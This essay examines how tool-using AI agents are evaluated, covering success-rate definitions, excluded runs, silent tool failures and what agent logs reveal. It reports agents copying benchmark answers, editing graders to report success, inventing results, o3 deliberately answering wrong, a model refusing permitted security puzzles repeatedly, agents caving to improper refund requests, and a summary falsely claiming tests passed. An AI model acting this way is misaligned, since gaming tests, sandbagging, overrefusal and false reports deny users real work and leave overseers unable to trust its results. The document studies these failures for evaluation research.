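The study uses three names for the fraction 95/109. The researchers had listed specific treatments and procedures that an oncologist would expect in each answer, such as a particular combination of drugs, and counted how many appeared. "Completeness" is an accurate name for this. The results section also calls it a "success rate", the same term it applies to the 56 out of 64 tool uses, and the abstract calls it "decision-making accuracy". *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, uses only the last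 name in its summary of the study, reporting that the agent "markedly improved decision-making accuracy" on 20 patient cases without giving a denominator.

Unwanted statements lower accuracy but not completeness, so an agent that recommended every known treatment to every patient would score close to 100% on completeness. The share of correct paragraphs has the opposite weakness, since an agent could score well by writing only a few safe sentences. The two figures are informative together, and Ferber and colleagues rightly report both.

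The abstract also compares the 87.2% with 30.3% (33 of the 109 expected statements) for GPT-4 alone. Without tools, GPT-4 couldn't measure a tumour, and in some cases it answered that it couldn't solve the problem. Part of the improvement therefore comes from access to the patient's data. The tools were meant to provide that access, but "decision-making accuracy" suggests that both systems had the same information.

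The tool figures also depend on the denominator. The agent carried out 56 of the 64 required tool uses (87.5%) and missed the other eight. It also made two unnecessary calls, both of which failed. If these were all its calls, its tool-call success rate was 56 out of 58, or 97%. Llama 3 70B, which the researchers tested for comparison, carried out 25 of the 64 required uses (39%). It failed in another 27 and made 62 unnecessary calls that failed. On the same assumption, its tool-call success rate was 25 out of 114, or 22%.

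In some runs, GPT-4 refused to discuss medical images. The researchers discarded those runs and started again until it stopped refusing, so all five percentages cover only runs without a refusal. A clinician using the agent would have encountered the refusals, and no completion rate is available for it.

### When only finished runs count

In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) explicitly made this kind of exclusion part of their definition of success. They asked teams of agents to find a hidden particle in simulated collision data from a public physics challenge. Of the 122,124 collisions in the data, 772 (about 0.6%) involved the particle. The agents had to estimate that share, give the particle's mass and the statistical evidence for it, and submit a file with a score for each collision.

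The researchers ran each configuration 16 times in August and September 2025. They counted a run as successful if the agent ended the project or used all its allowed calls, reported the requested values, and submitted a valid score file. By the definitions above, this success rate is a completion rate with a format check. They gave results only for successful runs.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 succeeded in all 16 runs and o4-mini in 14. GPT-4o succeeded in five according to the text and four according to the table of methods. But GPT-4.1 missed the particle it was supposed to find in 12 of its 16 successful runs. It reported a signal in the other four, and in one of those a coding mistake led it to put the signal at almost 100%.

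One failed run also produced a very good analysis. The physicists measured quality as the factor by which the agent's analysis made the signal stand out more clearly. The four models' averages ranged from 1.28 to 4.46. In a later experiment, the researchers told the agent to aim for 20 and let it check its progress. One run got above 15, which specialists would consider high, but the agent kept trying for 20 until it ran out of calls, so the run failed and the result was excluded.

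Diefenbacher and colleagues chose their definition because they couldn't calculate the quality factor without a valid score file. But the exclusions create a selection problem. GPT-4o's average of 1.28 comes from at most five of its 16 runs, and most of the others failed because the agent formatted the score file incorrectly. If formatting mistakes are unrelated to the quality of the physics, the average is only less precise. If runs with poor analyses are also more likely to end with a broken file, the average is too high. It could also be too low, since an ambitious analysis is more likely to run out of calls, as the excluded run did.

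Counting only completed runs can also put the worse of two agents ahead. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A finishes all ten and gets seven right, while agent B finishes only the five easiest and gets four right. B leads by 80% to 70% on completed runs, but A leads by 70% to 40% on all runs.

One remedy is to compare agents only on tasks that all of them solved. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) does this when measuring efficiency, the share of an agent's calls that contributed to the result, so no agent gains an advantage by failing the hard tasks. However, the shared tasks are likely to be the easier ones, and if two agents have few successes in common, there is little to compare. The method also can't replace a success rate, because every agent's success rate on the shared tasks is 100%.

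It is simpler to count unfinished runs as failures when measuring success. Researchers can fairly make exceptions, such as repeating a run stopped by a network outage, if they set the rule in advance and report how often they used it. A refusal by the model does not justify a repeat, because it is part of how the agent behaves. Researchers who exclude runs can at least report how many remain. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* leaves out runs that exceeded a set limit but gives the denominator of each figure in its tables.

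### Calls that return without an error

A tool call can return without an error and still do the wrong thing. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 office tasks, such as sorting messages into folders or scheduling a meeting. Each configuration attempted each task once, and fixed checks and a model judge decided whether the run passed. The best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its 1,170 calls returned without an observed failure.

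In one task, the agent had to sort unread messages by applying a series of rules in order. It made 29 calls, created the three required folders, later created them again, and was still retrieving messages when it reached its limit. Six fixed checks passed because each tested only one condition. The run still failed because the judge found that the agent hadn't finished.

A task success rate counts failures caused by faults in the test as well as the agent's own mistakes. In 54 of the tasks, the agent lacked a necessary tool or the mailbox belonged to the wrong person. These faults don't explain the low pass rate, however, since Sonnet did worse on the other 152 tasks, passing 28.3%. A software fault may have mattered more. After an agent moved a message, the mailbox could still appear unchanged when the agent checked it.

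A tool-call success rate also doesn't reflect calls that the agent never makes. GPT-5 failed 71 of the 206 tasks without calling any tools. Those runs add nothing to the numerator or denominator of its tool-call success rate, which was 92.1%. Singh and colleagues therefore also report the share of runs with at least one call and no failed calls, which was 57.8% for GPT-5.

Even deciding whether a call executed can require reading the server's reply. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,509 questions that required real online tools, such as maps and search engines. A server sometimes returned the standard web code for success with a message that the request had failed, for instance because it couldn't find an address. A program that checked only the code would count this as a success, so the researchers had a language model read the replies. Their tool-call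 success rate requires only that the call ran without an error, while a stricter measure requires correct arguments and the expected result.

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of agents on long tasks with many tools, found that for most models, runs with more call errors were less likely to succeed. But when nearly every call executes, the remaining failures must have other causes. In the geographic tasks described earlier, Pothuri and colleagues found that agents failed mostly because they left out operations or performed them in the wrong order, and seldom because of malformed calls.

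The drug-research agent ChatDRex offers a way to locate such failures. It helps researchers look for new uses for existing drugs by running analyses on networks of genes, proteins and diseases. Süwer, Bagemihl and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex*, report three accuracies:

| Measure | What has to be right | Result for DIGEST |
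|---|---|---|
| Tool-Accuracy | The choice of tool | 0.87 |
| Call-Accuracy | The call itself | 0.79 |
| Answer-Accuracy | The agent's account of the tool's results | 0.68 |

The DIGEST tool tests whether a set of genes has related functions. The agent has to explain the tool's output in words, and experts judged the explanations. A model judge gave them a score of only 0.29. For three other tools, Tool-Accuracy was at least 0.99 and Call-Accuracy at least 0.95. Those tools have no Answer-Accuracy score because the software passes their results to the user unchanged.

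The figures help a developer see where to work next, but their meaning for a user is less clear. The definitions allow two readings. If each accuracy is a share of all the questions, the user gets a faithful explanation 68% of the time. If each stage counts only the questions that passed the one before, the share is 0.87 × 0.79 × 0.68, or 47%. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because the questions contained keywords that pointed to the intended tool. Answer-Accuracy measures only whether the agent reported the tool's results correctly, not whether the genes really are related or a drug would work.

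### Choosing a measure, and how rankings reverse

Each of these measures has a use. Tool-selection accuracy helps a developer who is rewriting tool descriptions check whether the model now picks the right tools. The tool-call success rate is the right measure for someone maintaining the tools, since a sudden drop probably means a broken server or a changed format. The completion rate matters when runs are expensive and a crash would waste one.

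Subtask completion is a useful measure for long tasks that almost every agent fails, because a success rate near zero doesn't show whether an agent nearly finished or never started. It works best when reported with the success rate. *DecArena* (2026), a test of teams of agents, reports the accuracy of individual tool outputs as partial credit, explicitly not as a substitute for success on the whole task.

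Answer accuracy among completed runs suits users who can tell immediately when a run has failed and can easily do the work another way, because they mainly need to know how far to trust the answers they get. For most other purposes, including any claim that an agent can do a specialist's job, the task success rate over all runs is the appropriate measure. Whether a successful run must also have a sound log depends on what the user needs the result for.

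The choice of measure can determine which agent ranks highest. In each comparison below, the agent named first leads on one measure and loses on the other.

| Source and agents | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs with calls and no failed call: 96.6% and 94.7% | Tasks passed: 29.6% and 33.5% |
| Fan and colleagues, search questions: Kimi K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Calls that match the reference: 73.2% and 72.8% | Calls that return the expected result: 36.8% and 62.0% |
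| Cao and colleagues, shop tasks: Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Tasks with the right outcome: 68% and 61% | Right outcome and no violation in the log: 16% and 27% |

The first reversal is weak evidence about the two models because it depends on differences of four and eight tasks out of 206, and each model attempted each task only once. A repeat could change the order. The second reversal occurred because Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose Google's search tool more often than Kimi K2 did, and that tool failed less often than the alternatives. The two models wrote almost equally good calls. The second measure is the better guide for choosing a model to use with those tools, but much of Claude's lead might disappear if the tools were equally reliable.

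Reading the logs can reveal faults in runs that were counted as successes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models as customer service agents for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with four runs per task. The benchmark passes a run if it leads to the right outcome, such as the correct refund in the database. GPT-5 then read every log and checked six conditions, including whether the agent had followed company policy, described it correctly, and reported prices and dates as the tools returned them. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and the setting, broke at least one condition.

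GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested, and it came out best. That is a reason for caution about its lead, though it doesn't affect the order of the other two. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that had the right outcome but a reported violation, and confirmed about 95% of them. A more serious doubt about the ranking is that all violations count equally. An agent that calls a ticket "forbidden to refund" when the policy has a narrow exception fails just like one that invents a confirmation number. Mistral's violations seem not to have been mostly trivial, at least in the airline setting, where the most common kind was misreported data, including miscalculated refunds and made-up flight details. If they had been, its users might still prefer it.

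## What does the log show that the final answer hides?

Cao and colleagues found broken rules in the logs of runs that had reached the right outcome. A log can also show that a pass or fail result is misleading. Some agents pass a task without doing the work it was meant to test, and others fail because of a broken tool or a mistake in the task.

People who rely on a score infer that the agent has a certain ability and will perform safely and just as well outside the test. A pass or fail alone can't confirm any of this, so Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation requires log analysis.

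### Passing without doing the work

The simplest shortcut is to look up the answer. In cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected from several organisations, agents working on cybersecurity puzzles found the secret strings in online blogs, and agents asked to fix bugs copied the repair from later versions of the code, which the testers had left accessible. Other agents edited the evaluation software to report a success. The final answer in such a run can be identical to the answer in an honest run.

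Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for this kind of behaviour by using a language model to search agent logs. They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and searched the logs from four of the benchmarks. In eight cases on one of the four, AssistantBench, whose questions require a web search, an agent came across the benchmark's answers online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had to find the closest place to eat near a state park in Connecticut that was open at 11 pm on Wednesdays. It found a page listing that exact question with the answer, McDonald's, noted that the page seemed to be a benchmark for AI systems, and then searched for a McDonald's near the park to confirm it. In another case, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a summary of a research paper and chose not to use it. Counting visits to such pages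 would therefore exaggerate the cheating, so a reader has to check what the agent did after each visit.

Agents also invented results. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce the findings of a published paper by running its code. In one run, o4-mini couldn't complete the simulations needed to compare several scheduling methods, so it submitted what it called "best-guess answers" based on how such methods usually behave. There were only a few methods to choose from, so such a guess could easily be right. In another run, DeepSeek V3 got errors from a script and edited made-up values into it.

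Kapoor and colleagues print these examples without their scores, so it isn't clear how much the shortcuts raised the results. They also checked samples of the language model's findings by hand and confirmed 87% to 100% of them. But those samples covered other behaviours, such as whether the agent had followed instructions, and the check couldn't reveal cases the language model had missed.

The most serious problem Kapoor and colleagues found was in an agent's scaffold. τ-Bench tests agents as airline customer service staff, and its official software includes an agent that shows the model worked examples before each task. Those examples included actual tasks from the test. The team discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded all the results from that agent. A grader who looked only at tool calls and final answers would have missed the leak, because it was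 in the inputs at the top of the log.

### Failing through no fault of the agent

Broken tools and crashed software can make an agent look worse than it is. In the same set of logs, the agent met such an obstacle in 56% of failed runs on AssistantBench, 44% on SciCode (a set of scientific programming problems) and 40% on CORE-Bench. These percentages don't measure how many failures the obstacles caused, because 28% of the SciCode runs that made at least some progress had met one too. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have made some other mistake if the tools had worked. To find out, they would have had to restore each run to the point of failure, fix the problem and let the agent continue.

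A low score can also come from faulty grading. AssistantBench's instructions are to return a blank answer if the information can't be found, but the scaffold's instructions were to explain the problem and set a marker to "false". Some agents followed the scaffold, and the grading program marked their explanations wrong. Kirgis and colleagues list similar cases. On CORE-Bench, the grading program accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

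A model can lower its score by giving wrong answers on purpose, which would look like ignorance without the log. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes did this on science questions. In one log, o3 reasoned that too good a result would count against it and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

Refusals are a more common problem. The UK AI Security Institute found many when it reviewed its 6,390 cybersecurity logs in October 2025. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had each made ten attempts at each of 71 puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent must find a hidden string and enter it with a submission tool. The review identifies the models only by codes.

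The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the puzzles and noticed that a model labelled B4 often refused to take part. They then measured the length of every log. About 30% of B4's logs were around 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those logs were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this in the submission tool, which rejected it as a wrong answer, and B4 then apologised again. It used the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Almost none of the calls were malformed, so a tool-call success rate would not have revealed the problem.

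The effect of the refusals on B4's score depends on which puzzles it refused. The main measure was the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. If B4 had refused at random, it would still have made about seven real attempts at each puzzle, and its score would have changed little. If it refused the same puzzles every time, nobody learned whether it could solve them. The second seems closer to the truth, because in a sample of ten puzzles that no model solved, B4 ran almost no code on seven.

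The UK AI Security Institute wanted to know what the models could do, and for that purpose a refusal is closer to a missing result than to a failure. Counting refusals as failures does make sense for a success rate.

Three other models gave up without refusing outright. They declared the puzzle impossible, asked the user for help, or summarised their progress and stopped calling tools. It is harder to say whether these models' scores were too low, because the review did not test whether they had run out of ideas or would have kept working with a different prompt.

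### Half of the airline tasks were faulty

Kirgis and colleagues studied the airline tasks in τ-Bench in detail, using a simple agent without the leaked examples. In these tasks, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to look up and change bookings in a database while following the airline's written policy. The study covered 50 tasks and 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its main measure was pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would pass the same task five times out of five.

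The researchers first looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% and for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. The second pattern is suspicious because an agent that follows the policy carefully will fail if the answer key breaks the policy. The researchers used these cases to develop a rubric for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also received the log, the policy and the answer key.

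Under the rubric, the judge first checks that the run failed and that the agent followed the written policy and did what the customer asked, within reason. The judge then looks for a fault in the task itself, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy or the database, or one that accepts only one reading of an ambiguous request. The judge flags the task only if such a fault is the best explanation for the failure.

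GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty and Sonnet flagged 33. The researchers then checked every task by hand and found 25 faulty. GPT-5 had caught 23 of these and Sonnet 24, but GPT-5 had also flagged 12 sound tasks and Sonnet 9. If the researchers had relied on either judge alone, they would have thrown out about two thirds of the benchmark.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key requires the agent to cancel a basic economy ticket, although the booking meets none of the policy's conditions. |
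| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instructions don't specify which one. |
| The database, a tool or the grading program is wrong | 8 | The tool for upgrading a seat changes the price but not the cabin. |

Averaged over the 13 models, pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The average on the 25 faulty tasks must have been 1.6%, since (40.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 20.8.

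The evidence that the 25 removed tasks were faulty comes from the hand check. The doubling adds no evidence, because removing tasks that agents nearly always fail raises the average whether the tasks are faulty or just difficult. No choice of 25 tasks to remove could have raised the average above 41.6%, so the researchers removed almost exactly the tasks that agents found hardest. The 40.0% covers only the sound tasks, and agents might score higher or lower on the other 25 if someone repaired them.

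The rubric also excluded any run that had passed, so the search could not find tasks that agents passed by mistake. A search for undeserved passes might have brought the average back down.

The hand check has some independent support. A team at Amazon had flagged 24 of the same tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. Even if only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged were faulty, that would be 40% of the benchmark.

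The paper is inconsistent about whether the model judges saw the pass or fail result. The main text states that they did not, but according to the appendix they received failed runs, and the first step of the rubric is to check the result. A judge that has been told a run failed may be quicker to blame the task, which might explain some of the sound tasks that the judges flagged. The hand check should have corrected most of these errors.

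The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues used a model judge to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Granting an improper refund and failing to complete a legitimate booking both count as failing the task, although the difference would probably matter to the airline. With only 13 tasks, the exact ratio could change with a different set of customers.

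### Three errors that chemists found

In specialised fields, it can take an expert to spot a mistake in a log. When Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues compared their chemistry agent Quntur with Claude Code, the graders found errors in calculations that had finished normally and produced plausible reports.

One task asked for the rate at which formaldehyde fluoresces, or gives off light after absorbing energy. Formaldehyde is normally flat, but it bends into a shallow pyramid in the state from which it gives off light. A chemistry program finds a molecule's shape by moving the atoms along the forces on them until those forces disappear. If the molecule starts perfectly flat, no force pushes any atom out of the plane, so the program can stop at the flat shape, like a ball balanced on top of a ridge. A chemist checks whether the shape is stable by calculating how the molecule vibrates.

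All five Claude Code runs kept the flat shape and skipped this check. They also left the vibrations out of the fluorescence rate, which depends on them. Three of the Quntur runs first reached the same flat shape, but the agent then moved the atoms slightly and found the pyramid. A reader who saw only the reported rate would not know which shape the molecule had. The structure file shows the shape, and the log shows that the check is missing.

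Another task was to calculate the chemical shifts of hydrogen and fluorine atoms in two molecules. Chemists measure these shifts by nuclear magnetic resonance, which places a sample in a strong magnetic field. The electrons around each nucleus shield it from part of the field, and a chemistry program calculates the amount of shielding, σ. The chemical shift, δ, is the difference between the shielding in a standard reference compound and the shielding in the molecule:

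δ ≈ σ(reference) − σ(molecule)

If the shielding of a hydrogen nucleus is 25 in the molecule and 32 in the reference compound (both figures are invented), the shift is 32 − 25 = 7. The agent therefore has to run the same calculation on the reference compound, which differs between hydrogen and fluorine. Four of the five Claude Code runs left out one or both reference calculations and reported either the shieldings themselves or improvised differences. One of the five Quntur runs left out both and scored 45 out of 100.

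Shieldings and shifts are both measured in parts per million, so a reader can't tell from the units that the agent has reported a shielding as a shift. But a chemist who saw a shift of 25 for hydrogen atoms on a benzene ring would be suspicious straight away, because their shifts are usually about 7. The chemist could then work out the cause from the log, which contains no calculation for the reference compound.

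The third error is drawing conclusions from calculations that stopped too early. Many quantum chemistry methods start with a guess and refine it until the result stops changing, or converges. A calculation that runs out of steps before converging can still leave an energy in the output file, but that energy may be far from correct. In the acetic acid task with added water molecules, the agent had to use three, five and then seven water molecules and judge whether the predicted acidity moved closer to the experimental value. In several Claude Code runs, some of these calculations were incomplete or had not converged, but the report still drew a conclusion about the trend. A table of the predicted acidities would not show which values came from unfinished calculations.

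Quntur made similar mistakes, though less often according to Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues. In one run, it had to simulate a chloride ion in water at 300 K. The simulation averaged about 403 K, and the report did not mention this. The mistake is the same kind as in the invented ubiquitin run, but about ten times as large. The graders gave the run 75 out of 100.

### Do only outcomes matter?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a peculiarity of the test may not happen again. Some people would object that "a win is a win", because an agent that gets the right result by an unexpected route has still shown that it can get it. On this view, testers have no reason to prescribe a different route, and they can test for dangerous behaviour separately. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses testing with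 real use.

This reply is convincing when the agent looked up the answer. Claude found the McDonald's answer because researchers had posted the benchmark online, and looking up a posted answer won't work for a new question. The reply is at least as convincing for scientific calculations, because when nobody has measured a quantity, the main reason to trust the answer is that the agent used a sound method.

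The reply is weaker when the unexpected route is legitimate. For instance, it would be unfair to fail the geographic agents that skipped an operation in the reference solution but still produced the right output. Even looking up an answer can be a relevant skill. A real attacker can read the same blogs as a cybersecurity agent, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that such successes show some ability, possibly an important one.

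Some of the harm that testers find in logs also shows up in outcomes, if they define outcomes broadly enough. An improper refund changes the airline's database, so a fixed program could count improper refunds separately from other failures. But no database records the options an agent considered and rejected. In one of Apollo's tests, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly, and only its reasoning log distinguishes that run from an ordinary correct answer.

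### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Another objection is that the real problem is badly made benchmarks. If the tasks were sound, the tools worked and agents couldn't access the answers, people could take the scores at face value. Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle, but reply that even careful testers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents become more capable.

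Their airline study partly supports the objection. The contradictory answer keys and the broken upgrade tool were there before any agent attempted the tasks, and a person who worked through each task carefully could have found them. Pothuri and colleagues had specialists do this for the geographic tasks before running any agents. A simple program could also have found the leaked examples by comparing them with the test tasks.

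These faults remained in a well-known benchmark, though, and the failed runs helped to locate them. Checking every task thoroughly takes a lot of expert time, so it makes sense to start with tasks that the best agents fail more often than the weaker ones. The log of a failed run often points to the contradiction.

The reply is most convincing for shortcuts, because whether they matter depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. A later version of the code does no harm until an agent searches for it, and removing it doesn't prevent the next agent from editing the grading program. A benchmark that worked well for last year's agents may therefore give misleading scores this year, so testers need to read at least a sample of logs whenever they try a new agent. The risk is smaller for an agent with only a few fixed tools and no access to the web or the grading software. For that kind of agent,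 a benchmark that specialists have checked task by task may be nearly enough to prevent undeserved passes.

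## What can a careful reader of the log still miss?

A grader who knows the field can read every line of a log, judge it honestly, and still pass a wrong answer. The tool output in the log may be incomplete, and the log may omit some of what happened during the run. Even experts check only part of what they read, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### When the tool leaves something out

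Some calls that do the wrong thing without returning an error can be recognised from their arguments or the reply, but others look entirely normal. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) searched for the second kind in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. They defined a silent failure as a call that seems to succeed but gives a result that is incomplete, ambiguous or otherwise inadequate for the task, with nothing to alert the agent or the user.

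The researchers took a random sample of 63 biological databases and similar resources, which agents reach through more than 285 tools. For each resource, a language model compared the documentation, the website and the programming interface, and listed places where information might get lost. An agent then answered test questions about these suspected faults, and the model judged whether each fault had appeared. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the resources by hand and repeated the tests.

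The paper reports confirmed silent failures in 91 of 198 test cases (46%). For seven of the 15 resources, more than half of the cases failed. The highest rate was 75%, for Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity. These rates don't estimate how often a scientist would get a bad result, because each test targeted a suspected fault. The paper also describes the choice of the 15 resources inconsistently, as random in one place and as based on documented faults worth investigating in another.

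Most of the failures began before the result reached the agent. The databases' own interfaces caused 52 of the 91, and the wrappers (the code connecting an interface to the agent) caused another 25.

| Resource | What goes wrong | What a log reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| EMDB (molecular structures) | A search returns at most 1,000 of more than 61,000 entries. | Up to 1,000 valid entries |
| BV-BRC (microbial genomes) | The wrapper drops the measures of genome quality. | A genome record with no quality measures |
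| ChIP-Atlas (proteins that bind DNA) | The database files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3. | Valid results for SMAD3 |
| ChIP-Atlas | The agent treats a score of 500 as a raw count, although the scale is logarithmic. | The score and the agent's wrong explanation |

A specialist could catch the last error from the log alone, and might notice that the genome record has no quality measures. Catching the other two requires knowing how the database works.

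In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested how badly such omissions mislead a checker, using the research assistant of a historical archive in New York. One of its search tools fetched at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", even for 1920, a year with 4,772 documents. Three language models judged whether the tools' output supported 30 false answers, such as a claim that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments, but rejected them every time after Jeffries rewrote the output to state its limits.

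A human checker would have had the same text and no better way to find the missing documents. The verdict also depends on the question the checker is asked. In a further test with 46 false answers that agents had actually written, Jeffries gave the models the missing facts. The models still accepted the answers 61% of the time when asked only whether they were supported, but rejected all of them when asked whether they were correct. A grader using a rubric that covers only faithfulness to the tool results can therefore pass an answer it has reason to think is false.

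The remedy is to query the database directly or read the tool's code. This takes expertise in each database, but each tool has to be checked only once, rather than for every run, unless the tool or the database changes. A coding agent may be able to do part of the work. When Jeffries told one to inspect an old version of the archive's software, it found the known faults that were still present and 12 others. However, Jeffries wrote its instructions already knowing some of the faults.

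### When the agent doesn't open the result

The log can also omit all or part of a result that the tool reported correctly. Software that runs agents often saves long results to a file and gives the agent only a pointer or a table of contents. The log then contains only the parts of the file that the agent opened.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied this with PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Agents had to run simulations to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the agent received the simulation report directly, with the middle cut out when the report exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, it received a table of contents and could open any section.

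PHREEQC can also write selected values to a second file, with more digits than the report. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs when they were given a table of contents, and they often answered from the second file instead. One question asked for the pH of water after adding sulphuric acid. The report gave 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read the second file, truncated the value instead of rounding it, and chose 2.750, one of the wrong options.

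To separate this effect from differences in the simulations, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions. They then continued from that point three times with the report and three times with the table of contents. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely skipped the report, and the table of contents had no detectable effect on its accuracy.

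The wrong options typically differed from the right one only in the last digit, so the test was unusually sensitive to this habit. Few chemists would care whether a pH was 2.750 or 2.751, but an agent that ignores the main report could also miss something more serious in it.

A careful reader of the GPT-5.1 log could catch the mistake, because the log shows that the agent read 2.75065, answered 2.750 and never opened the report. In some other runs, the second file contained a different quantity, so the right value appeared nowhere in the log even though the simulation had calculated it. A reader of such a log can't tell whether the simulation was wrong or the agent overlooked a correct result.

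Zhang and colleagues could tell, because they rebuilt the agents' input files from the logs and ran all 11,007 simulator calls again. The results for GPT-5.2 on the 137 questions with numerical answers show where it lost accuracy:

| Stage | Report given directly | Table of contents |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation produced the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| The agent saw that value, if the simulation produced it | 96.6% | 90.7% |
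| The agent answered with it, if it saw it | 95.3% | 82.4% |
| All three (the product) | 59.8% | 46.7% |

The simulations were about equally good in both conditions, and most of the loss came after the agent had seen the right value. The agent also got some questions right without seeing the value, for example by choosing the nearest option. GPT-5.4 also skipped the report in 42% of runs, but its overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions, so its score did not reveal the problem.

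### What re-running a calculation costs

Re-running worked well here because PHREEQC gives the same output every time and the logs contained every input file. Molecular dynamics simulations usually don't repeat exactly because they start from random velocities, and a repeat can take as much computing time as the original. If the log omits an input file or the software version, an exact repeat may be impossible.

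Comparing the re-run with the agent's answer can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues read 58 of the numerical runs by hand. In 52 of them, they agreed with the program about where the agent had failed. In five of the other six, the program had found the right number, but that number belonged to a different solution or reaction step.

Re-running also doesn't show whether the agent simulated the right thing. Someone has to set up the problem independently to check that, which is slow and can leave some cases unresolved even when an expert does it. A PHREEQC user with eight years of experience did this for 75 of the questions, which took about four and a half hours, or 3.6 minutes per question. This person answered 60 correctly and two incorrectly, and didn't choose an answer for the other 13 because the simulation matched none of the options.

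### When the log and the final state disagree

The log can also be wrong about what the agent's actions did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that controls a web browser. One participant asked it to order a pizza and two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

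A grader can address this by inspecting the final state, in this case by opening the cart. For a scientific run, the grader would open the files the agent left behind. This is usually quick, but only if the researchers have kept the files or a copy of the environment, which takes storage and planning. A website or shared database may have changed by the time anyone looks.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found, however, that the logs of 72% of the failed runs it studied contained earlier evidence against the error. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A person reading the log could do better if they notice the evidence.

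### What experts don't check

Experts don't always look for errors they could easily recognise. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers wrote questions about their own published papers, then looked for faults in the answers from a system built on Mixtral, a model from 2023. All ten noticed answers that misinterpreted their papers, but only one set out to check the citations. Another happened to notice a false citation because it got the expert's own name wrong.

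The experts then went through the answers again with a list of 34 questions about possible errors. The number who reported false citation details rose from one to eight according to the paper's table, although only five are named in the text. Some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers a second time. The experts read answers rather than tool-call logs, but they knew the source material as well as anyone could. A checklist is easy to write, but the experts found this one tiring to use.

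Long logs make selective checking more likely. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a technology company, participants found the logs repetitive and hard to return to. One task was calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed.

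In the second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. They recognised only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

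Better presentation can make graders more confident without making them more accurate. The third study tested an improved display that linked the requirements to the log. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with it and 35 out of 48 with the original display, which is no real difference. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the original.

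Agents also write persuasive summaries of their own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final summaries with logs from a collection of 5,851 programming sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims, and on average the summary referred to about one action in 11. Leaving out routine steps is reasonable, but some summaries also included things that hadn't happened. In one, the agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files for text and hadn't run any tests.

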